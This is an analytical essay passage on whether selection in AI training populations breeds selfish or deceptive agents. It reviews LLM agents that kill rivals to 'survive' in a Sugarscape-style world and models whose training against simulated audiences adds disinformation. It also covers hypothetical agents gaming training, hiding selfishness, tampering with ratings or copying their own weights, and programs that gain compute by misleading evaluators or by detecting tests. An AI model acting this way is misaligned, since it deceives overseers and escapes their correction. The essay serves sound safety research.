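In a closer comparison, the researchers kept the population and the copying and changed only the source of the rewards. They tested pairs of these agents on a version of the game without opponents, where the pairs only had to fetch flags. Pairs scored 14 flags per match when trained with the standard points and 23 when trained with evolved rewards.

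Selection may not explain all of that difference. The standard points leave out seven of the 13 events, including being tagged and conceding a capture, whereas the evolving agents had weights for all 13 from the start. The researchers did not include a run with fixed random weights for all 13 events, which would have separated the benefit of a richer reward from the benefit of evolving it.

The penalty for being tagged is the closest thing in this game to a fear of death, but the researchers gave it to every agent, and its weight is not among the three they plotted. Raising or lowering a weight by 20 per cent never changes its sign, so selection could not have turned the penalty into a reward or added a motive outside the list. It could only change how much weight an agent gave to events that people had already judged good or bad.

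An agent's lineage ended when another agent was copied over it, and none of the 13 weights covered that event. The agents could not learn about it either, because they saw only the screen and their game points. Selection also favoured winning as a team. The program compared two agents by estimating how a team of copies of one would do against a team of copies of the other, so an agent that collected rewards at its partner's expense would have tended to be replaced.

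### Inherited rewards in simulated ecosystems

In Capture the Flag, the researchers decided that winning agents should be copied. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn when natural selection was the only feedback. Each simulated organism inherited one neural network that chose its actions and another, the evaluation network, that rated its situation. The organism learned to act in ways that led to higher ratings. If the evaluation network gave harmful situations high ratings, the organism would learn to seek them and would probably leave fewer offspring.

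Populations that both learned and evolved were more successful at surviving to the end of the simulation than populations that did only one. Selection can therefore supply a usable reward without a designer. But we can't tell from a population's survival which goals its members inherited, so this result is weak evidence about self-interest.

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, measured the inherited goals directly. Their world contains up to 450 prey, which eat food items, and up to 50 predators, which eat prey. An agent dies if its energy falls below zero, and the risk of death also rises with age and hunger. Agents with enough energy can reproduce. At each step, an agent's reward is

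w₁ × (items eaten) + 0.01 × w₂ × (effort) + 0.1 × w₃ × (closeness of the nearest prey) + 0.1 × w₄ × (closeness of the nearest predator)

where effort and closeness range from 0 to 1. Suppose a prey agent has a food weight w₁ of 10 and a predator weight w₄ of −20. It gets 10 for a meal and loses 1 at each step while a predator is at closeness 0.5. A negative w₄ therefore acts like fear.

Offspring inherit the four reward weights with random changes, but each starts life with a new, random network and has to learn how to behave. In XLand, by contrast, inheritance is Lamarckian, and a copy keeps everything its parent has learned. Starting with a random network also makes inborn fear useful. A prey agent's network is lost when the agent dies, unlike in Neural MMO, so any warning about predators must come from its inherited reward or from encounters it survives.

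The weights started close to zero. Kanagawa and Doya ran their standard world five times for 10.24 million steps, or nearly 500 generations of prey. Both species evolved a liking for food in every run. If chance alone had decided the sign of the prey's food weight, it would have ended positive in all five runs only about 3 per cent of the time.

Fear was less consistent. Most prey evolved it in three runs, but in the other two most evolved a positive weight for predators. The prey in those two runs also evolved a strong liking for one another. The researchers suggest that staying in a group reduced each animal's need to avoid predators.

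Both strategies could coexist. In one run, the prey split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. One lived in larger groups, while the other was more solitary and turned away from predators more sharply. By 9 million steps, the more solitary lineage had overtaken the other.

Chance could easily produce a split of three runs to two. Varying the predators gives better evidence for selection. When predators had larger mouths and could catch prey more easily, prey evolved stronger fear and a stronger liking for company. When food was more plentiful, most prey had a positive predator weight, even though there were more predators.

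A liking for food was not universal either. Among predators with large mouths, the average food weight became negative, and it was positive in only one of the five runs analysed. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that less greedy predators avoided wiping out their prey. In a sixth run, predators with high food weights died out after the number of prey fell suddenly. The researchers excluded that run and others in which a species died out from the comparison. With the most plentiful food, they analysed only five of 13 runs. The reported motives are therefore those of populations that survived, which may make restraint look more common than it was.

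The researchers also replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls that took 10 units of energy from an agent that fell in. In all five runs that lasted, agents evolved a liking for the pitfalls, not the fear the researchers had expected. Food had accumulated around the pitfalls because agents that fed there often died. An agent with enough energy could survive several falls, and the extra food helped it reproduce, so selection favoured the liking even though it put the individual in danger.

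In these experiments, selection produced motives that nobody wrote into the agents. People still chose the four things an agent could like or dislike, and the agent's own survival was not one of them. An agent received no reward for staying alive or having offspring, and no penalty for dying. Its inherited likes and dislikes often helped it survive, but the simulation could not show whether it would value survival when there was no food to find and no predator to avoid.

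### Language models that run out of energy

Language models come closer to expressing a concern for survival in words. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight commercial models in control of agents in a world inspired by Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which agents compete for resources. Each agent lives on a grid, uses energy at every step and dies when it runs out. It can collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

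The researchers did not instruct the agents to survive, but their prompts strongly hinted at it. They told each agent that it would "die" without energy and could "attack and kill" others. In the main simulation, they also showed each agent its age, parent and descendants at every step, and asked for its "thoughts and feelings". Preliminary tests with milder wording for attacks produced similar behaviour.

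In the test of extreme scarcity, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other energy on the map. The researchers repeated the test with one sentence added to the instructions: "You are a player in a simulation game." In a separate experiment, they told a single agent to collect treasure in the north within 20 steps. The route was either safe or crossed a poison zone, and the instructions warned the agent that it would die soon after stepping on the poison. The table gives results in per cent.

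| Model | Attacked | Attacked, with game sentence | Obeyed, safe route | Obeyed, poison route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

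The study's abstract reports attack rates of over 80 per cent in the strongest models, but only GPT-4o reached that rate, and five of the eight models never attacked. Similarly, the fall in compliance from 100 to 33 per cent applies to only three models. Another three, which were among the larger models, always obeyed despite the poison.

The samples are small. The percentages and their reported spreads fit six trials per model, which would mean that GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 8 per cent of the time. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current models.

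The results do not fit a general survival drive, which should make a model both more willing to attack and less willing to enter the poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but always obeyed the order to cross the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to cross, but it never attacked, and it shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. These models may have been responding to each scenario separately.

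The poison experiment resembles the choice between ten coins and eight, because an agent has to weigh its task against its survival. But an agent whose only goal was the treasure may also have had little reason to cross, if it expected to die on the way. Agents that always obeyed advanced fewer than seven squares on average when there was poison, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route to the same place, so they apparently died before reaching the treasure.

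The attacks are harder to explain this way, since the agents in that experiment had no task. Before one attack, an agent wrote that it needed to preserve its existence and apologised to its victim. Masumori and Ikegami think that models learn such reasoning from human text, which is full of people trying to survive. GPT-4o attacked less when a sentence in its instructions described a game, and they interpret this as a sign that its earlier behaviour reflected a genuine survival instinct. But the drop also fits a model that had been continuing a survival story until it was given that sentence. What an agent writes is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because a model can produce a convincing character who wants to live without having that motive in other settings.

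None of this behaviour came from selection in the simulation, because the models' weights stayed fixed. In a separate experiment with plentiful food, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially. Offspring ran on the same model as every other agent, so there were no inherited differences in motive for selection to act on.

### Models trained to win over an audience

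Competition did change the models' weights in an experiment that El and Zou (2025) report in *Moloch's Bargain*. The title is their term for competitive success that a model achieves by sacrificing honesty or safety. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, then each chose the one they preferred. One training method taught the model to imitate the majority's choice. The other also taught it to predict the audience's comments on both messages. A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked new messages for false or harmful content, and humans validated its judgements.

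The table shows the effect of the second method. A win rate of 50 per cent against the untrained model would mean no improvement.

| Task and model | Win rate | Type of problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
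| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One sales pitch, for example, described a watch case as made of silicone, although the product description did not give the material. A post about a bombing raised the number of deaths from 78 to 80. Both models also used more populist language in the campaign statements and encouraged harmful behaviour more often in the posts. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which won more often and contained less disinformation.

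The headline percentages in the abstract give a more dramatic impression. The 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The sales figure is based on Llama's 56.3 per cent win rate after the simpler training, which increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7 per cent. The 14 per cent rise comes from Llama after the other method. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

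El and Zou found that the improvement in sales carried over to human participants, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the original's in 520 of 925 pairs. But winning and deception are less closely linked than the paper's title suggests. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by about 40 per cent in relative terms, while its win rate in sales hardly changed. Some of the increase may be a side effect of fine-tuning, and a comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages could test this.

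The experiment also had no co-evolving rival, because both messages came from the same model and the audience stayed the same. The losing message was discarded, but no model was eliminated, and each model had exactly one successor. The experiment could therefore show how a judge's preferences change a model, but not how rival models would change one another.

The deception did not benefit the model either. A false claim about a watch case helps the seller, but the model's continued existence did not depend on whether anyone bought the case. The model learned to produce more of what its audience chose, which is different from self-interest.

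### Where selection changed a motive

Kanagawa and Doya give the clearest case of selection producing a motive, because the agents' likes and dislikes started near zero, passed from parent to offspring and changed with the conditions for survival. Selection also changed motives in Capture the Flag, but only by adjusting the importance of events that the researchers had already labelled good or bad. Ackley and Littman show that evolved goals can guide learning, but they give less evidence about what those goals were. The Sugarscape attacks and the deceptive sales pitches are examples of competitive behaviour that arose without selection among models.

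None of these studies gave an agent a clear choice like the one between ten coins and eight. Researchers could test this directly by evolving two populations in the same world, one in which successful agents reproduce and one in which the program picks parents at random. They could then offer agents from both populations a reward that they could collect only by ending their own existence. If agents from the first population refused more often, even when they had nothing else to gain by continuing, selection would be the likely cause.

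## Is this a struggle for existence or a form of breeding?

The table applies the five questions from the first section to ordinary single-agent training and to five systems that train populations of agents. "AlphaStar" here means the later league.

| System | What varies? | What does it copy? | What does it discard? | Does fitness depend on the other agents? | What controls the copying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
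| Single agent | Nothing at any one time | Nothing | The old weights, at every update | No | There is no choice to make |
| AlphaStar | Weights and opponents of twelve learners | Learners, as frozen opponents; imitation agents, at restarts | What an exploiter has learned | Barely | A timetable and win-rate thresholds |
| XLand | Weights, settings and training tasks | Learners that do better on validation tasks | The learners they overwrite | For places, but not for scores | A ranking on tasks the engineers chose |
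| POET | Walkers' weights and courses' numbers | Walkers that win a place; courses whose walkers score at least 200 | Beaten walkers; the oldest courses and their walkers | Yes | Scores on each course |
| Neural MMO | Weights of each species | The current weights of a random species | Bodies only | No | Chance, with equal odds |
| PopuLoRA | Adapters | Altered children of top-ranked members | The lowest-ranked teacher and student | Yes | Ratings from matches |

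Some of these answers need qualifying:

- **Single agent, variation:** Random sampling of the training data could send an update in many directions, but the run follows only one of them.
- **AlphaStar, fitness:** An exploiter that succeeds early leaves more frozen copies, but those copies have no descendants. The January 2019 league may have selected more strongly, depending on how the program chose the parents.
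- **XLand, fitness:** A learner can lose its place to another learner of its generation, but its score depends only on players from earlier generations.
- **POET, discarding:** A successful course has more offspring than an unsuccessful one but does not last any longer.
- **Neural MMO, copying:** A species whose members live longer has more of them alive at once, but it supplies no more of the new agents.
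- **PopuLoRA, variation:** Members share a frozen model that can take up tens of gigabytes and differ only in their adapters, which Creus Castanyer and colleagues put at tens of megabytes each. Selection can therefore act only on what the adapters change.

XLand, POET and PopuLoRA meet all of Lewontin's conditions. If those conditions were enough to produce selfishness, these three systems should be producing it.

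### Why Hendrycks expects selfish AI systems

In 2023 Hendrycks argued that natural selection will probably favour selfish AI systems. He was thinking mainly of systems that compete in markets and armed forces, but the first half of his argument relies only on Lewontin's conditions. Companies, armies and individuals will use many different AI systems. Developers base new systems on earlier ones or imitate their rivals' successes, so each generation resembles the last. Users also adopt some systems more widely than others.

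The second half of the argument is that selection usually favours selfishness. Suppose a company uses two AI systems, one that is easy to switch off and one so involved in daily operations that switching it off would be expensive. The second is more likely to stay in use and to influence later systems. Similarly, an AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it may earn more for its owner.

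Animals sometimes help others, usually relatives or partners who can return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either reason for helping will protect people. He expects AI systems to resemble one another far more than they resemble us, and to gain little from our help once they outperform us at everything.

His broad definition of selfishness covers any behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends this. An AI that takes over people's jobs is selfish by this definition even if it has no concept of a person. Boudry and Friederich use a narrower definition, in which an AI is selfish if its own continued existence is one of its unconditional goals, regardless of what its designers want. This is close to what the previous section called self-interest.

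The two definitions apply differently to a cocker spaniel. One could say that the spaniel's genes manipulate breeders by producing floppy ears, which lead the breeders to make more spaniels. Boudry and Friederich consider this description technically correct but gratuitous, since the breeders wanted floppy ears. The dog itself need not be selfish. An AI companion so charming that its users refuse to give it up is a similar case. Hendrycks may be right that such systems will spread, but we can infer little from their spread about what they want.

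### What domestication changes

Boudry and Friederich's reply to Hendrycks rests on the fact that Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dogs meet the conditions, since they differ in temperament, puppies inherit some of those differences, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But selection has made many kinds of dog less aggressive, because breeders have favoured meekness and obedience, and people often kill dogs that attack them or prevent them from breeding. They argue that Hendrycks shows AI systems will undergo selection in Lewontin's minimal sense, but then predicts the results of blind selection, which has no breeder.

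Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Domestication is a matter of degree, and house cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. AI systems are still domesticated by this standard, since developers decide which ones to build, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich also count evolutionary algorithms as domesticated, because people still decide whether to start, change or stop them. By that reasoning, XLand, POET and PopuLoRA are all domesticated.

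Hendrycks anticipated this objection. He thinks competition leaves the breeders little freedom, because a company that selects against selfishness may lose to one that does not. If a company chooses an AI to help it beat a rival, he sees little point in calling the choice artificial selection.

In reply, Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed. Passengers and regulators punished airlines for accidents and security failures. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988, for example, revealed security failures at Pan Am that led to costly settlements and contributed to its bankruptcy. Competition favours whatever customers and regulators reward, which can include safety.

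The comparison with aviation works best for faults that people can see. Plane crashes are obvious, but an AI could have an unwanted motive that never affects its test results. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's observation that breeders can select only visible traits, while nature acts on every internal organ. Darwin was explaining why natural selection is so powerful, but his observation also implies that domestication can miss hidden faults.

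Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that neural networks are opaque, and compare engineers to early plant breeders, who knew nothing about the molecular basis of heredity and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident. They conclude that opacity does not make selection blind in the way that favours selfishness. This is right in that a breeder's ignorance alone gives selfish individuals no advantage, but a hidden trait can still spread if it accompanies one the breeder wants, as the poison did in the potatoes.

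They qualify their reply by noting that domesticated does not mean safe, because breeders can select for aggression, as they did with some fighting dogs. They add that an army could likewise control the reproduction of its AI systems and select the most lethal ones.

The second limit concerns AI systems that "go feral" by copying themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be a grave danger if the copies also varied and competed for computing power or money. Even then, they do not think blind selection is inevitable, because intelligent systems might plan their own successors. They therefore disagree with Hendrycks mainly about how likely people are to lose control of AI reproduction, and how much that control matters when competition limits people's choices.

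### Where a league fits

Suppose an owner of fighting dogs always breeds from the winner of a fight. The owner controls reproduction, so the dogs are domesticated. But the owner doesn't choose which trait to breed for. A stronger bite, a higher tolerance of pain or some trick that nobody has noticed could win a fight, and which one does depends partly on the other dogs.

PopuLoRA works in much the same way. The engineers decided that highly rated members would reproduce, but a teacher's rating depends on what the students find difficult. XLand is closer to ordinary breeding, because every agent faces the same tasks and the engineers choose them. AlphaStar's main agents train against one another at length, but none of them is used to produce offspring.

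A league that copies its winners is therefore domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, but its engineers have less control than a dog breeder over which traits spread. They can still change the rules, as XLand's researchers did when they changed the score that determined which agents were copied.

Blind selection would require the agents to control their own reproduction. Boudry and Friederich illustrate this with Robotic Park, a thought experiment by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. The army walls off a huge area and fills it with robots that fight for control of a robot factory. The winners program the factory's 3D printers to make more robots like themselves. People built the park but do not choose which robots reproduce. A robot can reproduce by seizing the factory, whereas PopuLoRA's members have no control over the step that creates their children.

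Hamon and colleagues' simulated ecosystem, where nobody chooses the parents, is closer to Robotic Park. The researchers still designed the world and could stop it at any time, so the agents resemble wild animals in a fenced reserve.

Training populations are more Darwinian than the AI market that worries Hendrycks in that their lines of descent are clearer. Companies borrow ideas from many competitors at once, and Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when lines of descent mix in this way. A copy in XLand has one parent, and a child in PopuLoRA has at most two. A useful trait can therefore spread through a lineage much as it does in animals, although both populations are tiny.

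### Why scores cannot distinguish between motives

An agent games training when it behaves well in training to influence what training does to it. It might play well because it does not want the program to overwrite it. In a competing population, an agent can lose its place as well as have its weights changed. This seems to make training gaming more likely, although the threat does not by itself favour agents that care about it.

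Suppose some agents in a population want to win, while others want the program to keep them and understand that winning is how to achieve this. If both kinds win 70 per cent of their games, they receive the same rating and leave the same number of copies on average, so their shares of the population change only by chance.

A gradient update does not distinguish between the two motives either. It makes actions that earned reward more likely, whatever reasoning produced them. If both motives lead to the same actions in every training game, switching between them would not change the reward. Training may still favour one, perhaps because it is easier to learn or was more common at the start, but not because of the threat of replacement.

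A wish to survive could spread by selection only if agents differed in how strongly they had it and their copies inherited the difference. The agents would also need to know that copying takes place and have some idea of what determines it. Boudry and Friederich use "situational awareness" to mean an AI's understanding of what it is, how people trained it and how it affects the world. A chess program has none, and XLand's agents receive no information about the ranking that determines which of them are copied.

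The wish to leave copies would then have to improve an agent's chances of being a parent, which it could do if the standard for copying kept changing. Imagine that before each round the program announces whether it will copy the agents that win most or those that use the least computing power. An agent that cares only about winning ignores the announcement, while one that wants to leave copies adapts to it. Suppose both kinds leave equally many copies when the standard is winning, but those that want to leave copies leave twice as many when it is low computing use. If the two standards alternate, the agents that want to leave copies would grow from 1 per cent of a large population to a majority within 14 rounds.

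But an agent that wants to follow the announced rules would do just as well. An agent that wants to survive has an advantage over an obedient one only if it can affect copying in ways the rules do not allow, for example by altering the ratings or copying its own weights elsewhere. AlphaStar's agents can only give commands in a game. PopuLoRA's teachers write code that the training program runs, which would give them such an opportunity only if that code could access the ratings. The more control agents have over their own copying, the less the process resembles breeding and the more it resembles a struggle for existence.

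The advantage must also persist through the training between rounds of copying. If thinking about replacement distracts an agent and reduces its reward, gradient updates will tend to remove the habit.

The agent's exact goal also matters. An agent that only wants to avoid replacement can settle for third place among PopuLoRA's four students, because the program removes only the lowest-ranked one. But selection favours survival only when it leads to more descendants. Agents that rank higher would leave more children, so selection would favour their motives over the wish to avoid replacement.

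### Does the argument presuppose selfishness?

Selfish agents that understand their training might defeat domestication by hiding their selfishness. Hendrycks compares them to people who are aggressive only when they expect to get away with it. Societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, and he thinks one reason is that such people know when to restrain themselves.

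Boudry and Friederich agree that selfish agents with situational awareness would try to subvert their domestication. But an agent has a reason to hide its selfishness only if it is already selfish, so using deception to explain where selfishness comes from risks being circular. They add that a Darwinian explanation would require selfishness to increase gradually over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect this.

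The charge is fair if deception is meant to explain how selfishness arises. It is a weaker objection to the claim that hidden selfishness could persist, since the selfishness might have another source. A language model could learn it from human text, as Masumori and Ikegami suggest. An agent might also protect itself because surviving would help it achieve almost any goal, an argument that Boudry and Friederich mention but set aside. Self-preservation would then be only a means to another goal, but it would still give the agent a reason to behave well while the program was selecting which agents to keep.

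If such an agent scores as well as the others, selection won't tend to remove it or multiply it. A league could therefore preserve a selfish motive that began elsewhere.

### Harris's model of selection for deception

Deception could also spread without a selfish motive. In Harris's model, AI systems design their successors and so control variation, but people control reproduction by allocating computing power, which makes the systems domesticated.

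Each program n has a fitness fₙ, which represents the computing power that people allocate to its descendants. Let Qₘₙ be the probability that program n designs program m, and let yₙ be the amount of program n in the population. The amount of program m in the next generation is the sum, over all the possible parents n, of

Qₘₙ × fₙ × yₙ

Suppose one unit of a program with fitness 2 designs program A with probability 0.75 and program B with probability 0.25. The next generation then contains 1.5 units of A and 0.5 units of B.

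The possible programs form an endlessly branching tree, and no lineage returns to an earlier point on it. Average fitness can fall, as it does if every program designs a slightly worse successor. A program's own fitness can also be a poor guide to how much its lineage will grow. One program might have a fitness of 3 but produce descendants with a fitness of 1, while another has a fitness of 1 but produces descendants with a fitness of 2. After four generations, the first lineage has grown by a factor of 3 and the second by a factor of 8.

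Harris therefore adds a condition he calls η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and can only make further copies of itself. This ensures that the best programs found so far are never lost. Harris proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, nearly the whole population eventually comes close to the highest fitness any lineage can reach.

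To study deception, he divides fitness into two parts:

fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deception

The second part is the extra computing power that an AI gains by misleading its human evaluators. Programs inherit capability and deception independently, so becoming more deceptive never makes an AI or its descendants less capable. The sum can reach its maximum only if both parts do, so under η-locking and limited fitness the population evolves towards maximum capability and maximum deception.

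Suppose the best honest program has a fitness of 1, and an equally capable deceptive one has a fitness of 1.3. If both have locked copies, the deceptive lineage grows 1.3 times as fast per generation. If the two start equally common, the deceptive one is about 14 times as common as the honest one after ten generations.

Assuming that deception doesn't reduce capability makes the result clearer, but deception could spread even if it did. If the deceptive program earned only 0.8 for capability, its total of 1.1 would still beat the honest program's 1. The evaluators would then be selecting a program that is both less useful and more deceptive. If the deceptive program earned only 0.6 for capability, the honest program would win.

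Because the model assumes nothing about motives, it is not circular. A program can mislead evaluators simply because its ancestors' misleading answers attracted more computing power. The result therefore supports Hendrycks's broad claim about which behaviours spread, but it does not show that AI systems would become self-interested in the narrower sense of valuing their own survival.

Boudry and Friederich also ask why deception would increase unopposed over many generations. The model explains this only in part, because it shows how deception could build up but leaves out the possibility that people notice and change their criteria. Harris acknowledges this omission, and also that the model's AI systems do not communicate, form alliances or adapt to one another. How well the result applies to real AI systems depends heavily on how quickly evaluators can detect deception.

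### Would scoring by wins and losses help?

Harris tentatively suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment. An AI would then gain nothing by misleading people, because their opinions wouldn't affect how much computing power it receives. He also suggests capping fitness. Without a cap, very poor programs can continue to make up a large share of the population even as average fitness rises, because each new best program may also produce many useless descendants.

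Scoring by wins and losses seems to meet both suggestions, because a game's software determines the winner and a win rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. PopuLoRA's matches come close, since the training program checks answers by running code. El and Zou's sales pitches do not, because a simulated audience chose between them.

Agents can still exploit an objective score through reward hacking, which means scoring highly without doing what the designers intended. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Harris accepts that objective criteria would not prevent this. They would remove only the advantage of deceiving human evaluators.

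Winning can also require deceiving opponents. Hendrycks cites Cicero, an agent that Meta trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and form alliances. Cicero would cooperate with a human player and then turn on them. The rules determine the winner objectively, but they reward players who mislead others at the right moment. A population selected for winning such a game could become skilled at deceiving people even though no person judged its results. One cannot tell from the score whether the agents would also deceive their evaluators.

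Volkswagen installed software in its cars that detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran during them. The tests measured emissions objectively, but the cars polluted more on the road. An AI that could tell when it was being tested might likewise do well in the test and behave differently in ordinary use. This matters less within a league, where the agents are training for the matches themselves, than when engineers use league results to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere.

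People still choose the game, decide when to stop training and select the agent they will use. If those decisions depend on how an agent presents itself, deceiving people can again affect which agents have successors. Many useful tasks, such as giving advice, have no winner, so someone has to judge the results.

Harris's proof does not apply to a league, even one whose scoring meets his suggestions. In his model, each program has a fixed fitness, so the population has a definite maximum to approach. An agent's win rate in a league depends on its opponents, so there may be no such maximum, as in rock-paper-scissors. Scoring by wins and losses can remove the direct advantage of flattering a judge, but does not guarantee that the population will settle on the most capable agents.
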